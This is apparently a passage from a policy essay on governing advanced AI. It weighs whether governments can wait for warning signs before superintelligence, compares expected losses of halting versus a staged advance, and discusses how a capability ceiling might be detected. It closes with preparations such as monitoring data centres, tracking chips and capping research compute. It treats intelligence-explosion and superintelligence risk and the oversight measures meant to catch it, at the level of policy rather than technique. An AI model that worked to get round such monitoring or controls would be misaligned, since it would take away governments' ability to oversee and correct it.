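A sign is only useful if people still have time to act on it. In Plan A's default forecast, AI that outperforms the best experts arrives two months before superintelligence. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. On these estimates, a government that waited for such AI before ordering the monitoring technology would get it at least ten months after superintelligence arrived.

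The table can be used to estimate roughly how good the warning has to be. Suppose again that the chance of a high ceiling is 30%, and that a government relies on resilience but switches to a halt when it sees a sign. Suppose also that if the ceiling is low, there is a 20% chance of a false alarm and a needless halt. If the chance of a real sign coming in time is 60%, the expected loss is about 21, which is lower than the staged advance's 24. If the chance is only 40%, the expected loss is 26. This comparison makes waiting look slightly better than it is, because a government that advanced in stages could also react to signs.

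Evidence of a low ceiling would be just as useful, since it would let people drop expensive precautions. For a few tasks, such as noughts and crosses, the ceiling can be proved mathematically. For most others, the best evidence would be that systems from developers with different methods and very different amounts of computing power all levelled off at the same point, on a test with no maximum score. Even then, the systems might share a limitation that a new method would remove.

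Steady progress is weak evidence about where the ceiling is. In the logistic model of growth, AI that has reached a tenth of the ceiling still improves at 90% of its full rate, even though it is only about three doublings from the top. So AI might pass the level people fear before a ceiling becomes visible. Measurements of AI research have a similar problem. Ord shows that returns over a limited range can't rule an intelligence explosion in or out.

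People have often mistaken a pause for a limit. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* cited some evidence that AI progress had slowed and argued for dealing with more urgent harms first. A government that took the slowdown for a ceiling, which the article didn't claim, would have been wrong. Within about fourteen months, forecasting bots had matched teams of top human forecasters and AI agents had found their Navier–Stokes proof. Kokotajlo says that deep learning has overcome, within a couple of years, every barrier people have named. That record is a good reason to doubt the next claim of a barrier, but it can't rule out a ceiling, because it would look the same until AI reached one. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is how much data AI needs, but expects this to matter less in AI research, where developers can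 generate data in bulk.

Restrictions can also hide the ceiling. If governments forbid training above some level, scores will stop rising there, and nobody will learn whether AI could have gone further. A halt gives up much of the information that the fourth rule depends on, whereas a staged advance provides some at every step but risks going further than is safe.

Some preparations keep the choice open without stopping AI development. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop and test verification devices now, and governments to track chips and hire people who understand AI. He also suggests limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research, for example to 20%, with the other 80% going to customers. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If the ceiling proves to be low, the devices will have cost a few billion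 dollars, and the limit on research could lapse.
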